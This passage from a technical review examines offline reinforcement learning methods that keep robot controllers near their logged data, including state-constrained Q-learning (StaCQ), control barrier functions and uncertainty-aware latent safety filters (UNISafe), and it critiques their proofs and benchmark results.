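SAS counts a step as satisfying the Lyapunov condition if G_SAS is positive and does not rise on the next step. On the integer line, using the energy of the logged data, every step to the left has an energy of log 8. The best future peak is also log 8, so G_SAS is zero throughout. Each of the three steps to the right has G_SAS = log 104 − log 8 ≈ 2.56, and staying at 3 has G_SAS = 0.

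The three steps into the trap satisfy both parts of the condition, while every step of the safe run to the left fails the first. Subtracting the current energy reverses the ranking. An LDM gives the rightward steps a higher value because of what follows them, so a controller using it would avoid them.

The reversal is more direct in the proof of SAS's probability bound. The lowest peak there is a single number from the first set of imagined runs, so G_SAS falls exactly when the energy rises. Read literally, step 3 would therefore favor the run that most often moves to a pair no more familiar than the last. Since step 3 reduced costs in the experiments, either the code differs from the printed formula or the improvement has another cause.

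The bound is also weak at the settings used. Besides the part with the doubtful exponent, it contains the term exp(−2Mx²/T), where M is the number of runs imagined in step 3, T is their length, and x is how far a run can drift before leaving the permitted set, relative to the largest one-step change in G_SAS. With five imagined runs of 1,000 steps (the length of a Safety Gymnasium run) and x = 1, this term alone is 0.99. It falls below 0.05 only if x is above about 17, and Han and colleagues do not measure x.

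### From familiar to safe

SAS has to connect familiarity with low cost, since the DT receives no information about costs. The safety requirement is that the total discounted cost, the sum of ρ̂(s,a) times the cost c(s,a) over all pairs, does not exceed a limit d. Let C_max be the highest possible cost of one step. Han and colleagues say that restricting the agent to pairs with

ρ̂(s,a) ≥ d / (C_max · D)

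ensures that it meets the limit.

This is false in general. For example, if D = 1, C_max = 1, d = 20 and γ = 0.99, and the agent stays in a hazard forever at a cost of 1 per step, the occupancy of that state-action pair is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. This is above the required 20, so the pair is permitted, but the total cost is 100, five times the limit. When D = 1, any pair that has the maximum cost and passes the test uses up the whole cost limit by itself.

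The appendix avoids this case by assuming that the occupancy of every costly pair is at most d/C_max. This means assuming that the agent rarely visits each costly pair, which is close to what the argument was meant to establish. The assumption is still not enough when there are several costly pairs, since five with an occupancy of 20 each would satisfy it and again produce a total cost of 100.

Han and colleagues explain their results more modestly, saying that expert demonstrations concentrate in safe regions, so behaviour that resembles them tends to be safe. They also acknowledge that any safety guarantee depends on the coverage of the data.

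Their own figures suggest that this is only partly true of the Safety Gymnasium logs. The log for each of the 12 tasks includes at least one run with a cost of 100 or more, while the loosest limit is 80. An agent that copied all the logged runs exceeded the limit on six tasks, although imitation errors may account for some of this. An agent that copied only the safe runs exceeded it on one. Selecting those runs required the cost labels, because density alone does not show which runs are safe.

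## State-constrained offline reinforcement learning

A Lyapunov density model rates state-action pairs, so it rules out an unrecorded action even if that action leads to a recorded state. *State-Constrained Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hepburn, Jin and Montana, 2025) limits only the states, so its learner may take any action, recorded or not, that leads to a state in the dataset.

The state constraint removes the trap in Kang and colleagues' integer-line example. A state-constrained agent may take the unrecorded step back from state 3 because it leads to state 2, which is in the log, and the agent can then continue through logged states. But the agent must know that the step leads to state 2, and no record in the log shows this.

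### Batch-constrained and state-constrained learning

Fujimoto and colleagues call a policy *batch-constrained* if, in every state it visits, it takes only actions recorded in the log for that state. They proved that a policy's exact value can be computed from a log, whatever the reward function, if and only if the policy is batch-constrained. The result covers deterministic systems with finitely many states and actions. In these systems, a single record is enough to show where an action leads, but an unrecorded action could lead anywhere.

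Their algorithm for such systems, batch-constrained Q-learning, changes the ordinary value update in one respect. The maximum covers only logged actions, so training moves Q(s,a) towards

r + γ · max of Q(s′,a′) over actions a′ recorded in s′

BCQ, the neural version for continuous actions, generates actions similar to the logged ones, adjusts them slightly and picks the one with the highest estimated value.

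Other methods accept any action in the support of the behaviour policy. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says this is generally considered the least restrictive option, because a learner cannot reliably assess actions outside the support. State-constrained learning is less restrictive still, because whether it allows an action depends on the state the action leads to. DOSER, the method in *Beyond Penalization* (2026), also takes states into account. It models the distributions of logged states and logged actions separately, and uses both models to classify unfamiliar actions instead of treating them all alike.

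None of this contradicts the theorem of Fujimoto and colleagues, because a state-constrained learner uses information that the logged transitions do not contain. That information consists of which logged states can be reached from which others and the reward for each move. A map can supply it for a maze, but for a robot the learner has to infer it from the same log, and the inference can be wrong.

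### Values over pairs of states

Hepburn and colleagues call a state s′ *reachable* from s if some action takes the system from s to s′ in a single step. (Control theorists often use the word for states that a system can get to eventually.)

The learner assigns each pair of states a value, Q(s,s′), which is the total discounted reward for moving from s to s′ and acting as well as possible afterwards. *Estimating Q(s,s') with Deep Deterministic Dynamics Gradients* (Edwards, Sahni and colleagues, 2020) introduced this kind of value. The agent picks the next state with the highest value, and an *inverse model* then supplies an action that leads there. Actions with the same result share one value, so duplicating the available actions did not slow learning in that paper's tests.

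Edwards and colleagues proved that in a deterministic system where the reward depends only on the current state s and the next state s′, the highest Q(s,s′) in each state equals the highest Q(s,a). If outcomes are random, Q(s,s′) is the return the agent would get with the best possible luck. In a grid where every action had a random effect, the learned values were close to those for a grid with no randomness.

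State-constrained Q-learning moves Q(s,s′), for every logged s and every logged s′ reachable from it, towards

r(s,s′) + γ · max of Q(s′,s″) over logged states s″ reachable from s′

The state-constrained update takes its maximum over more options than the batch-constrained update, because the reachable pairs include every recorded transition and many pairs that were never recorded as transitions.

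### The maze

Hepburn and colleagues demonstrate the difference in a 10 by 10 grid maze. The agent can move left, right, up or down. Each move gives a reward of −0.1, reaching a star gives 10, and γ is 0.99. The log has only four runs, which pass through 57 distinct cells.

The batch-constrained policy reaches the star from 11 of those cells, no more than a policy that imitates the log, while the state-constrained policy reaches it from all 57.

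The gain comes from joining runs that pass close to each other. Suppose one run passes next to a cell that lies ten moves from the star on another run. That cell has a value of about 8.3, so stepping across to it has a value of −0.1 + 0.99 × 8.3, or about 8.1. A batch-constrained agent can't take that step because it isn't in the data, so it can switch between runs only where they share a cell.

However, the two learners did not start with the same knowledge. Hepburn and colleagues gave the state-constrained learner the rule that an agent can reach any neighbouring cell, which the batch-constrained learner has no way to use. The rule counts even walls as reachable, but this does no harm because no wall appears in the log. The maze experiment therefore shows how much a correct map can add to a sparse log, but not how well a learner would do if it had to learn the map itself.

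In a second maze, the runs lie further apart and the state-constrained policy cannot reach the star from every logged cell. Hepburn and colleagues show that allowing two moves between logged states would solve this, if the agent knew the dynamics perfectly. The cell between them need not be in the log, so the agent would gain reward by leaving the data for a step, which a guarantee of staying within the data would rule out.

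### What the theorems establish

The theory assumes a deterministic system, bounded rewards, finite starting values and a discount factor below 1. It also takes reachability as known exactly.

The convergence proof follows the usual proof for Q-learning. Unlike the undiscounted LDM backup, the update is a contraction, because each round that updates every pair multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

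For an incomplete log, the values converge to those of a modified Markov decision process (MDP, a model of states, actions, transitions and rewards) called the *state-constrained MDP*. This MDP keeps the original rewards but allows a move from s to s′ only if both states are in the log and s′ is reachable from s. A state outside the log leads to an artificial end state, with a reward equal to Q's initial value. The learned policy is therefore the best one for an agent that moves only between logged states.

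Another theorem guarantees that the values converge to the true optimum for the whole system if the learner encounters every state infinitely often. Batch-constrained Q-learning needs every state-action pair for the same result, which can mean four times as much data when there are four actions per cell, as in the maze. But if every state is in the log, the constraint excludes nothing, and every controller stays within the logged states. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee about staying within incomplete data. It also cannot apply literally to the hopper, because no finite log can cover a continuous state space.

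The comparison with batch-constrained learning is more useful, because it concerns incomplete logs. Theorem 3.7 states that, in a deterministic system, the state-constrained policy is worth at least as much as the batch-constrained policy from every logged state. The proof goes as follows:

1. If the only reachable pairs are the recorded transitions, the two updates are identical, so the policies have equal value.
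2. Now add one reachable pair that nobody recorded. The maximum at its starting state covers one more option, so it cannot fall.
3. If the maximum rises, the increase passes back to the states that lead there. If it does not, nothing changes.
4. The same argument applies to each further pair.

The theorem compares total rewards, so the state-constrained policy will take a short path that ends in a fall if that path has the highest total reward.

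### Dead ends in the log

Theorem 3.7 also requires, without stating it, that the agent can reach at least one logged state from every logged state it can enter. The agent can enter a logged state where this fails, and the maximum in the update is then over an empty set. The definition of the state-constrained MDP does not cover what happens next.

Suppose every recorded step has a reward of −1 and the log contains a loop through a state X. With γ = 0.99, a batch-constrained agent can follow the loop forever, for a value of −100. Another run stopped at its time limit in a state C, which the agent can reach from X in one unrecorded step, also with a reward of −1. If the learner leaves C's value at its initial 0, moving there appears to be worth −1, so the state-constrained agent goes to C. If every step from C onward actually has a reward of −10, the move is worth −1 − 0.99 × 1,000 = −991.

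Fujimoto and colleagues exclude this by requiring a *coherent* log, in which the next state of every transition also has a recorded action unless that state is terminal. They write that logs of whole trajectories meet this condition trivially. This is true of runs that end in a terminal state, but not of runs stopped by a time limit, because their last state has no recorded action.

If the log is coherent and reachability is exact, Theorem 3.7 holds and every logged state has at least one logged successor. The state-constrained agent can therefore remain among logged states until its run ends. Hepburn and colleagues do not state this guarantee.

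If the log is not coherent, it is possible to remove the dead ends before training. Their paper contains no such step, but we can construct one by a standard method from control theory:

1. Start with all the logged states.
2. Delete every state from which no remaining state is reachable.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round deletes nothing.

The deletion must be repeated because removing one dead end can create another. For example, a log might contain a single run through three states, A, B and C, where the only possible moves between them are A to B and B to C. The table shows how the result changes if one more move is possible.

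| Possible moves | At the start | After round 1 | After round 2 | Final set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B, B to C | A, B, C | A, B | A | empty |
| The same, and staying at A | A, B, C | A, B | A | A |
| The same as the top row, and B back to A | A, B, C | A, B | A, B | A, B |

A reachability check at each step would let the agent move from A to B in all three cases. In the top two rows, the agent cannot avoid leaving the logged data after that move.

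With n logged states, the procedure stops after at most n rounds of deletion. From every state that remains, the agent can reach another remaining state, so the final set is control-invariant. It is also the largest such set within the log, because the procedure never deletes a member of an invariant set. Before any member could be deleted, all its successors in that set would still be present, and they would prevent its deletion.

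The result is a special case of feasibility. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) calls a state feasible if some policy satisfies a constraint at every later step. If the constraint is to be in a logged state, the feasible states are exactly those that remain after deletion. The calculation also matches the backup for a Lyapunov density model applied to states alone, with an energy of zero for logged states and infinity for all others.

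Running state-constrained Q-learning on the surviving states would give the highest-value policy that never leaves them. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a similar approach to physical safety. It uses the log to identify the actions that still let the agent meet a safety requirement with a given probability, and restricts training to them.

Deletion can reduce reward because it removes high-reward paths that cannot continue indefinitely. A policy trained on the remaining data can therefore achieve less reward than the batch-constrained policy. The procedure may also delete a goal where a run ends, such as the star in the maze, along with the path to it. One remedy is to let the agent stay at the goal forever.

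The problem of dead ends does not appear in the main maze because its moves are reversible, unlike a hopper's fall. An agent at the end of any run can step back to the previous cell, so deleting dead ends would remove nothing.

The procedure is also very sensitive to errors in reachability. In the top row of the table, no state can remain in use forever. But if a learned model wrongly predicts that the agent can go from C back to A, the procedure keeps all three states and certifies a loop that does not exist. If the model misses a real link, the procedure can delete usable states.

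### StaCQ: learning which states are reachable

For robots, Hepburn and colleagues developed a neural algorithm called StaCQ. It first trains two kinds of network on the logged transitions. Forward models predict the next state from a state and an action, and inverse models predict the action that connects two states. StaCQ averages the predictions of seven forward models, f, and of three inverse models, I.

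To decide whether a logged state ŝ is reachable from s, StaCQ does the following:

1. The inverse model proposes an action, I(s,ŝ).
2. The forward model predicts where that action leads, f(s, I(s,ŝ)).
3. StaCQ accepts ŝ if the prediction misses it by no more than 10% in any dimension of the state.

The 10% is relative to the range of next states that the forward model predicts for random actions in s. If random torques could change a joint's next velocity by up to 2 radians per second, an error of 0.2 would pass. Testing every pair would be too slow, since a million states form a trillion pairs. StaCQ uses a spatial index to find the logged states within this range and tests only those.

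Edwards and colleagues used the same loop through an inverse and a forward model to correct proposed next states that the agent could not reach in one step. StaCQ uses the loop to test whether the agent can move from one state to another in one step. Most of the state pairs it tests are not in the log, so both models have to extrapolate. If they make compatible mistakes, the test accepts an impossible move.

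Hepburn and colleagues varied the tolerance on two datasets from a simulated two-legged walker. The "medium" dataset comes from a partly trained agent, and the "medium-expert" dataset adds expert runs. Scores are normalised so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

| Tolerance | Medium log | Medium-expert log |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82.6 | 115.7 |
| 5% | 92.6 | 114.2 |
| 10% | 92.2 | 116.2 |
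| 50% | 91.4 | 6.7 |

With a 1% tolerance, StaCQ found no reachable states in the medium log beyond the recorded successors. Raising the tolerance to 5% or 10% added about ten points, which is good evidence that unrecorded moves can help. On the medium-expert log, the same increases made almost no difference, and at 50% the policy failed almost completely. Hepburn and colleagues attribute this failure to states that the test wrongly classified as reachable.

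### How StaCQ trains its controller

StaCQ trains a critic, Q, alongside a policy, π. For each logged state s and each state ŝ that passes the reachability test, it moves Q(s,ŝ) towards

r(s,ŝ) + γ · Q(ŝ, f(ŝ, π(ŝ)))

Another network estimates r(s,ŝ) where it is missing from the log. StaCQ trains four critics and uses their lowest value to guard against overestimates.

The exact algorithm takes a maximum over logged states that are reachable from ŝ. StaCQ instead uses the state that the forward model predicts for the policy's own action, which may not be in the log. The target can therefore contain the value of an unlogged state, so the theorems about logged states do not cover this update. At a dead end, the network still extrapolates a value, and nothing marks the state as a dead end.

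The policy has two aims. Let s* be the reachable logged state with the highest value from s. Training adjusts π to maximise

λ · Q(s, f(s,π(s))) − (distance from f(s,π(s)) to s*)²

The second term pulls the predicted next state towards s*, but only as a penalty. If Q rises steadily by g per unit of distance as the next state moves past s*, the best compromise is to overshoot s* by λg/2. The policy lands exactly on the logged state only if Q is flat there or λ is zero. A larger λ gives more weight to estimated reward and lets the policy move further from the data.

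During training, StaCQ also adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.3 to the policy's action, to make it harder for the policy to exploit errors in the fixed forward model.

After training, the controller follows π without testing whether an action leads to a logged state, and it has no fallback action. Even a move that passes the reachability test may end somewhat away from its target, so the agent can start its next step from a state that is not in the log. The theory does not bound how these errors accumulate. The planner of Kang and colleagues also relies on a learned function, but it checks every candidate action before executing one.

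### Results on the D4RL benchmark

Hepburn and colleagues tested StaCQ on D4RL, a standard collection of logs from simulated tasks. They compared it with several earlier methods:

- BCQ, the batch-constrained method of Fujimoto and colleagues.
- TD3+BC, an actor-critic method that penalises a policy for deviating from the logged action. StaCQ's policy training resembles it, with a logged next state in place of the logged action.
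- IQL, or implicit Q-learning, which estimates good values without evaluating unlogged actions.
- RAMBO, which simulates runs in a deliberately pessimistic dynamics model.

The table gives average scores from the published paper. Each walking task has three logs, not counting those from random agents. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot must walk through a maze and earns a reward only at the goal, so the score is the percentage of runs that succeed. Each maze size has two logs.

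| Task | BCQ | TD3+BC | IQL | RAMBO | StaCQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 65.9 | 72.7 | 84.2 | 90.9 | 103.7 |
| Two-legged walker | 76.3 | 91.9 | 87.3 | 80.1 | 98.5 |
| Half-cheetah | 58.5 | 61.2 | 59.4 | 80.1 | 68.7 |
| AntMaze, small | 57.0 | 75.0 | 74.9 | 12.5 | 76.9 |
| AntMaze, medium | 0.0 | 6.8 | 70.6 | 19.8 | 47.3 |
| AntMaze, large | 0.0 | 0.1 | 43.6 | 1.2 | 35.7 |

StaCQ performed best on the hopper and the walker. RAMBO beat it on the half-cheetah (a running robot) and on all three datasets collected by random agents.

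Some of StaCQ's lead could come from tuning, because Hepburn and colleagues chose λ separately for each robot and used another value for one of the half-cheetah logs. When they used one setting for all the walking tasks, StaCQ's total over the nine logs fell from 813 to 771, still well above 693 for IQL and 677 for TD3+BC. When they tuned TD3+BC for each robot and gave it four critics, its total reached only 690.

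IQL did clearly better than StaCQ on the medium and large AntMaze tasks. StaCQ's results there varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of about 27 points on both medium datasets. Hepburn and colleagues suggest that IQL's policy extraction method works better when rewards are rare, and note that these mazes are notoriously hard for methods that use dynamics models.

This result is disappointing because the method's main attraction is joining up runs, which the mazes are supposed to test. A variant that learns its values only from recorded pairs of states did worse still, averaging 10 over the four medium and large logs. Using unrecorded pairs in the critic therefore seems to help, although the variant also differs in other ways, such as having a single critic.

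More recent methods have overtaken StaCQ on average. Its mean score over the 12 walking logs, including the random ones, is 71.6, which is 8.5 points below NEUBAY's and 12 below that of the best conservative method in the comparison by Ni and colleagues. On AntMaze, StaCQ's mean of 53.3 is well above NEUBAY's but about 12 points below that of the best other method that uses a dynamics model.

*RankQ* (2026) reports success rates of 67% to 82% on the medium mazes for three methods after offline training, including conservative Q-learning. Comparisons between papers are rough, because conservative Q-learning scored only 47% and 59% on mazes of the same size in a 2024 comparison. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) found that two methods based on diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise, slightly outperformed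 its own method on AntMaze. It attributes this to the need to plan whole trajectories when rewards are sparse.

All of these scores measure reward. Hepburn and colleagues did not report how often or how far StaCQ strayed from the logged states, so the results show that aiming for those states can produce good controllers, but not whether the controllers stay near them.

### Training a policy to return

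StaCQ trains its policy only in logged states, so it gives no direct guidance to an agent that has already drifted away from them. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024) address this with SCAS, a method introduced in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression*. SCAS adds random noise to a logged state and trains the policy to choose an action that a learned model predicts will lead from the noisy state to the recorded next state. The training gives more weight to next states with high value.

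SCAS scored a total of 411 on the six AntMaze logs, compared with 320 for StaCQ. With one setting for all logs, the two methods were nearly equal on the nine walking logs, at 765 and 771. When Mao and colleagues disturbed the robots' actions during testing, SCAS lost less performance than TD3+BC and conservative Q-learning.

This makes a controller more robust to small disturbances, but it does not ensure that any actions lead back to the data. If the hopper has tilted too far for any torque to right it, training can only favour the action whose predicted result is closest to the logged data.

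## Filters that treat unfamiliar states as failures

StaCQ and SCAS build a preference for familiar states into the policy. A *safety filter* is a separate component that checks the actions of any controller, whether a learned policy, a planner or a person with a joystick, and replaces an action only if it would lead towards failure. Engineers developed these filters to prevent physical failures such as collisions, but the same methods can keep a controller within the training data if leaving that data also counts as failure.

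### Control barrier functions

One common type of filter uses a *control barrier function* (CBF), a smooth function B of the state that is at least zero in a chosen safe set and negative everywhere else. Let Ḃ(s,a) be the rate at which B changes when the controller applies action a in state s. In every state, some available action must satisfy

Ḃ(s,a) ≥ −αB(s)

for a fixed constant α > 0. B may fall while the system is well inside the safe set, but the permitted rate shrinks to zero as B does, so the system cannot cross the boundary.

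Suppose a robot moves along a line towards a wall. The action is its velocity, and B is its distance from the wall in metres. With α = 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second when it is 2 metres away, but only 0.5 metres per second when it is half a metre away. If the robot had momentum and limited brakes, distance alone would not be a valid CBF, just as height alone did not work for the ball in the bowl.

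Given a CBF, the filter can change the controller's proposed action as little as possible. At each moment it solves

choose a to minimise ‖a − a_proposed‖², subject to Ḃ(s,a) ≥ −αB(s)

If the controller's proposed speed towards the wall is 3 metres per second at a distance of 2 metres, the filter reduces it to 2 metres per second. It leaves a proposed speed of 1 metre per second unchanged. When the action enters the dynamics linearly, as forces and torques do, the filter finds its action by solving a quadratic program, which can be solved fast enough for real-time control.

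Finding B is difficult because it requires a control-invariant safe set, a function that satisfies the condition throughout that set, and a model of the dynamics.

### Learning a barrier from safe demonstrations

Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, learned all of these from a log of only safe demonstrations, by which they mean that no run includes a failure or a state from which failure has become unavoidable. Whoever collects the data therefore has to recognise such states in advance.

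They train a neural network B with a loss that has three parts. It penalises:

1. values of B that are not clearly positive at logged states;
2. values of B that are not clearly negative at *contrastive* states, which stand in for the unsafe states missing from the log;
3. violations of the barrier condition at logged state-action pairs.

A CBF needs only one suitable action in each state, but the third part covers every logged action so that the filter permits as much of the demonstrated behaviour as possible.

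Castañeda and colleagues produce contrastive states by fitting a model of how likely each action is in each logged state. They then draw random actions, keep the unlikely ones and use a dynamics model to predict the state each would lead to after one time step. These states lie just outside the data, which helps place the boundary.

However, an unlikely action can lead to a familiar state. In Kang and colleagues' integer-line example, the data contain no step from 3 back to 2, so this procedure would use state 2 as an unsafe example even though the first part of the loss treats it as safe.

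The method works from camera images. An encoder turns each image into a latent state of a few numbers, and both the dynamics model and B operate on these. Castañeda and colleagues tested it in two simulations:

- **Navigation.** A round robot must reach a goal in a square room with an obstacle in the middle. The log has 5,000 two-second runs of random actions, and the proposed action always heads straight for the goal.
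- **Driving.** A car follows a corridor with four right-angled turns. The log has 450 five-second runs driven by a person, and the proposed action is always to drive straight ahead.

They compared the barrier with two filters that look only at the current step. The density filter permits an action if it is likely enough under the imitation model, and the ensemble filter permits it if several dynamics models give similar enough predictions of the result. The table shows the density filter at the strictest of three settings and the ensemble filter at the setting with the fewest collisions. Intervention is the sum of the squared changes to the proposed actions.

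| | No filter | Barrier filter | Density filter | Ensemble filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, time in collision or outside the room | 46.7% | 0.3% | 2.5% | 42.9% |
| Navigation, intervention | 0 | 109 | 189 | 53 |
| Driving, time in collision | 81.0% | 1.6% | 8.8% | 78.6% |
| Driving, intervention | 0 | 278 | 751 | 43 |

The barrier filter prevented more collisions than the density filter and changed the actions much less. Driving straight ahead is a familiar action until the car is close to a corner, which may be why a check on the current step intervenes too late or has to be very strict.

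Another weakness of the comparison is that the density and ensemble filters executed the original proposal when none of 200 random actions passed the test, so they stopped filtering just when the system was in trouble. The density-limited controller of Kang and colleagues, by contrast, had a fallback policy. Like Kang and colleagues, Castañeda and colleagues used failures as a proxy for leaving the data, and they did not test a Lyapunov density model.

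They also state that the filter has no invariance guarantee. Training encourages the barrier conditions at only a finite number of points, so no particular set is certain to be invariant. Solving the filter's optimisation problem therefore does not ensure that the system stays within the data.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and the LDM backup

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* is a method for computing the largest set in which a controller can avoid failure forever. It starts from a *margin* ℓ(s), which is negative in failure states and positive elsewhere, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The safety value of a state is the worst margin on the best available future trajectory:

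V(s₀) = max over a₀, a₁, … of min over t ≥ 0 of ℓ(s_t)

If V is negative, the system will fail whatever the controller does. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) illustrates this with the *Dubins car*, a standard test system that moves at a constant speed and can only steer. The car travels at 1 metre per second and turns at up to 1.25 radians per second, so its tightest turn has a radius of 0.8 metres. It must avoid a disc with a radius of half a metre. It follows that a car heading straight for the centre of the disc can no longer avoid a collision once it is less than about 52 centimetres from the edge.

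The present margin and the best achievable future margin combine in a recursion:

V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s,a))}

This is the LDM backup with the sign reversed. Multiplying both sides of that backup by −1 gives

−G(s,a) = min{−E(s,a), max over a′ of −G(s′,a′)}

A density limit c can be written as a failure margin ℓ(s,a) = log P(s,a) − log c, which is negative exactly when the density is below c. The safety value is then V(s,a) = −G(s,a) − log c, and G_c is exactly the set of state-action pairs with V ≥ 0. On the integer line with c = 1/8, every step to the left has V = 0. The first step to the right also has a margin of 0, but its V is −log 13, or about −2.56, because of the trap ahead.

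The main difference is where the margin comes from. A Lyapunov density model derives it from the data density, so one function G works for every level c. In a physical safety problem, the margin often comes from a classifier that separates failures from other states, so only level zero has a clear meaning.

Learned versions usually add a discount, in the form

V(s) = (1 − γ)ℓ(s) + γ · min{ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s,a))}

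This makes the recursion a contraction. It also avoids the discounted LDM's problem with units, since adding a constant to ℓ adds the same constant to V. However, it can still make a system look safe when failure is certain but distant. Suppose a system will fail in k steps, with a margin of 1 until then and −1 from then on. Its discounted value is 1 − 2γ^k, which is positive for k ≥ 69 if γ = 0.99, and for k ≥ 6,932 if γ = 0.9999.

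### Latent safety filters and false escapes

A margin for spilling the contents of a bag is hard to write down, so Nakamura and colleagues learn a world model from images and train a classifier to recognise failures in its latent states. They then use reinforcement learning on the world model's predictions to learn V and a fallback policy that chooses the action with the highest V. The resulting *latent safety filter* uses the fallback when V is too low.

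In a simulated task with cluttered objects, the filter reduced an imitation policy's safety violations by 63.6%. On a real robot arm, it corrected a human operator's movements that would have spilled an open bag of sweets. Nakamura and colleagues note that even a perfectly computed V would guarantee nothing beyond what the world model and the classifier had learned from their training data.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show that a world model can wrongly predict safety outside its training data. They trained one on images of a Dubins car in an environment with two failure regions, one of which the car never entered. When they gave the model a sequence of actions that would drive the car into that region, it predicted that the car would suddenly appear somewhere safe.

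False predictions of this kind, known as *hallucinations*, make V too high. The fallback policy may steer towards them because it chooses the action the model predicts is safest. A density check on the predicted states would miss the problem, since the car's predicted position is familiar even though the predicted transition to it is not.

### How UNISafe detects and avoids unfamiliar transitions

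Seo and colleagues' remedy, UNISafe, treats a transition as a failure if the world model is too uncertain about it. To measure that uncertainty, they train an ensemble of five or ten small networks that predict the next latent state from the current latent state z and the action a. The networks learn from the same log but start from different random weights. Their predictions tend to agree where the log contains many similar transitions and to differ elsewhere.

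Each network predicts a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, so that it can represent randomness in the system as well. UNISafe measures disagreement by the *Jensen-Rényi divergence*:

u = H(average of the predicted distributions) − average of H(each distribution)

Here H measures how spread out a distribution is. If all the networks predict the same wide distribution, the two terms are equal and u is 0, even though the system is noisy. If each network predicts a narrow distribution in a different place, u is large.

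For two one-dimensional predictions with the same standard deviation σ and means a distance d apart, the formula reduces to

u = −log[(1 + e^(−d²/4σ²)) / 2]

This gives 0 when the means coincide, 0.38 when they are 2σ apart, and at most log 2 ≈ 0.69.

UNISafe then extends the failure margin to cover disagreement above a threshold ε:

new margin = min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}

where κ is a positive scaling constant. This margin is negative if the classifier recognises a failure or if the transition into the state was too uncertain. Seo and colleagues put it into the discounted recursion above and train V and the fallback policy on the world model's predictions. An action that leads to an uncertain transition several steps later now gets a low value, just as an LDM gives a high G to an action that leads into a trap.

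LDM training takes each next state from the log, whereas UNISafe takes it from the world model. This lets UNISafe evaluate actions that are not in the log, but its values can be no more accurate than the predictions on which the ensemble agrees.

When the robot is running, the filter handles each proposed action as follows:

1. It predicts the next latent state and computes its safety value and the ensemble's disagreement.
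2. If the value is high enough and the disagreement is at most ε, it lets the action through.
3. Otherwise, it executes the fallback action, provided that the disagreement about that action is at most ε.
4. If the fallback action is also too uncertain, it halts the robot so that a person can intervene.

Step 4 works only for machines that can stop safely. A robot arm usually can, but a hopper in mid-air cannot.

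### What conformal calibration promises

The threshold ε determines what counts as unfamiliar. Seo and colleagues set it by *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. For a real robot playing the block-stacking game Jenga, the calibration used 30 runs that they had kept out of training:

1. For each run, compute the disagreement on every transition and find the level that 90% of them do not exceed.
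2. Sort the 30 levels and set ε to the 28th smallest.

If a new run comes from the same distribution as these 30, its level is equally likely to take any of the 31 places in the ranking, so the chance that it is no higher than ε is at least 28/31, or just over 90%. Therefore, with a probability of at least 90%, at least 90% of the transitions in a new familiar run will pass.

This limits how often the filter rejects familiar transitions, but it does not ensure that the filter catches unfamiliar ones, because the calibration data contain none. For example, a detector that assigned a disagreement of 0 to every transition would satisfy the limit without catching any unfamiliar transitions.

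In an experiment with the Dubins car, the log contained 1,000 safe runs and no failures, and the car had to avoid two regions it had never entered. The learned V correctly identified 95% of the unsafe states with the calibrated threshold, but only 43% when Seo and colleagues raised the threshold by 0.3. The higher threshold also satisfies the conformal guarantee, since it accepts even more of the familiar transitions.

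Exceeding the threshold is not enough to reliably classify a transition as unfamiliar, although Seo and colleagues write that it is. If 5% of familiar transitions exceed the threshold and only one transition in 1,000 is unfamiliar, about 98% of the alarms will be false, even if the detector flags every unfamiliar transition.

The guarantee also requires new runs to resemble the calibration runs. But a filter changes the runs by overriding actions, and the controller it filters may behave quite differently from the one that produced the log.

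### UNISafe in simulation and on a robot arm

The same Dubins car test compared ways of measuring unfamiliarity. With the density of the latent state alone, the resulting V missed 44% of the unsafe states, as one would expect if hallucinated states look familiar. Using the density of the latent state and action together reduced this to about 12%, and using ensemble disagreement reduced it to 5%.

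In another test, the car had to avoid a central obstacle, and the log combined 1,000 expert runs with a varying number of random ones. The table shows how accurately V separated safe from unsafe states, averaged over the two groups.

| Random runs in the log | Latent safety filter | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 84% |
| 50 | 84% | 93% |
| 100 | 75% | 92% |
| 500 | 97% | 97% |

UNISafe helped most when the log contained few or no failures, and the advantage disappeared once the data covered the dangerous region well. With 50 random runs, it kept the car safe from 82% of 181 difficult starting positions, compared with 63% for the ordinary latent filter. Over about 10,000 safe starting positions, the two were almost equal, at 97% and 98%.

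This test also shows that unfamiliar states are not always dangerous. A car that avoids the obstacle eventually leaves the area the log covers, which is safe. During training, Seo and colleagues used the car's true position to switch off the uncertainty penalty outside that area. A robot without this information would have had to treat successful escapes as failures.

In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. The log had 3,000 runs, including failures, and the tests used 1,000 starting positions. A run was incomplete if it ended without success or failure.

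| Filter | Success | Failure | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Uncertainty filter trained on successful runs only | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| UNISafe with density of latent state and action | 66% | 24% | 10% |
| UNISafe with variance between predictions | 54% | 18% | 28% |
| UNISafe with Jensen-Rényi divergence | 72% | 20% | 8% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate of the unfiltered policy, but it overrode 38% of the policy's actions, while the ordinary latent filter overrode 7%. A version of UNISafe that used a simpler variance measure failed slightly less often than the full method, although Seo and colleagues say the full method had the lowest failure rate. The simpler version also left far more runs incomplete, so the full method offers the better balance between avoiding failures and finishing runs.

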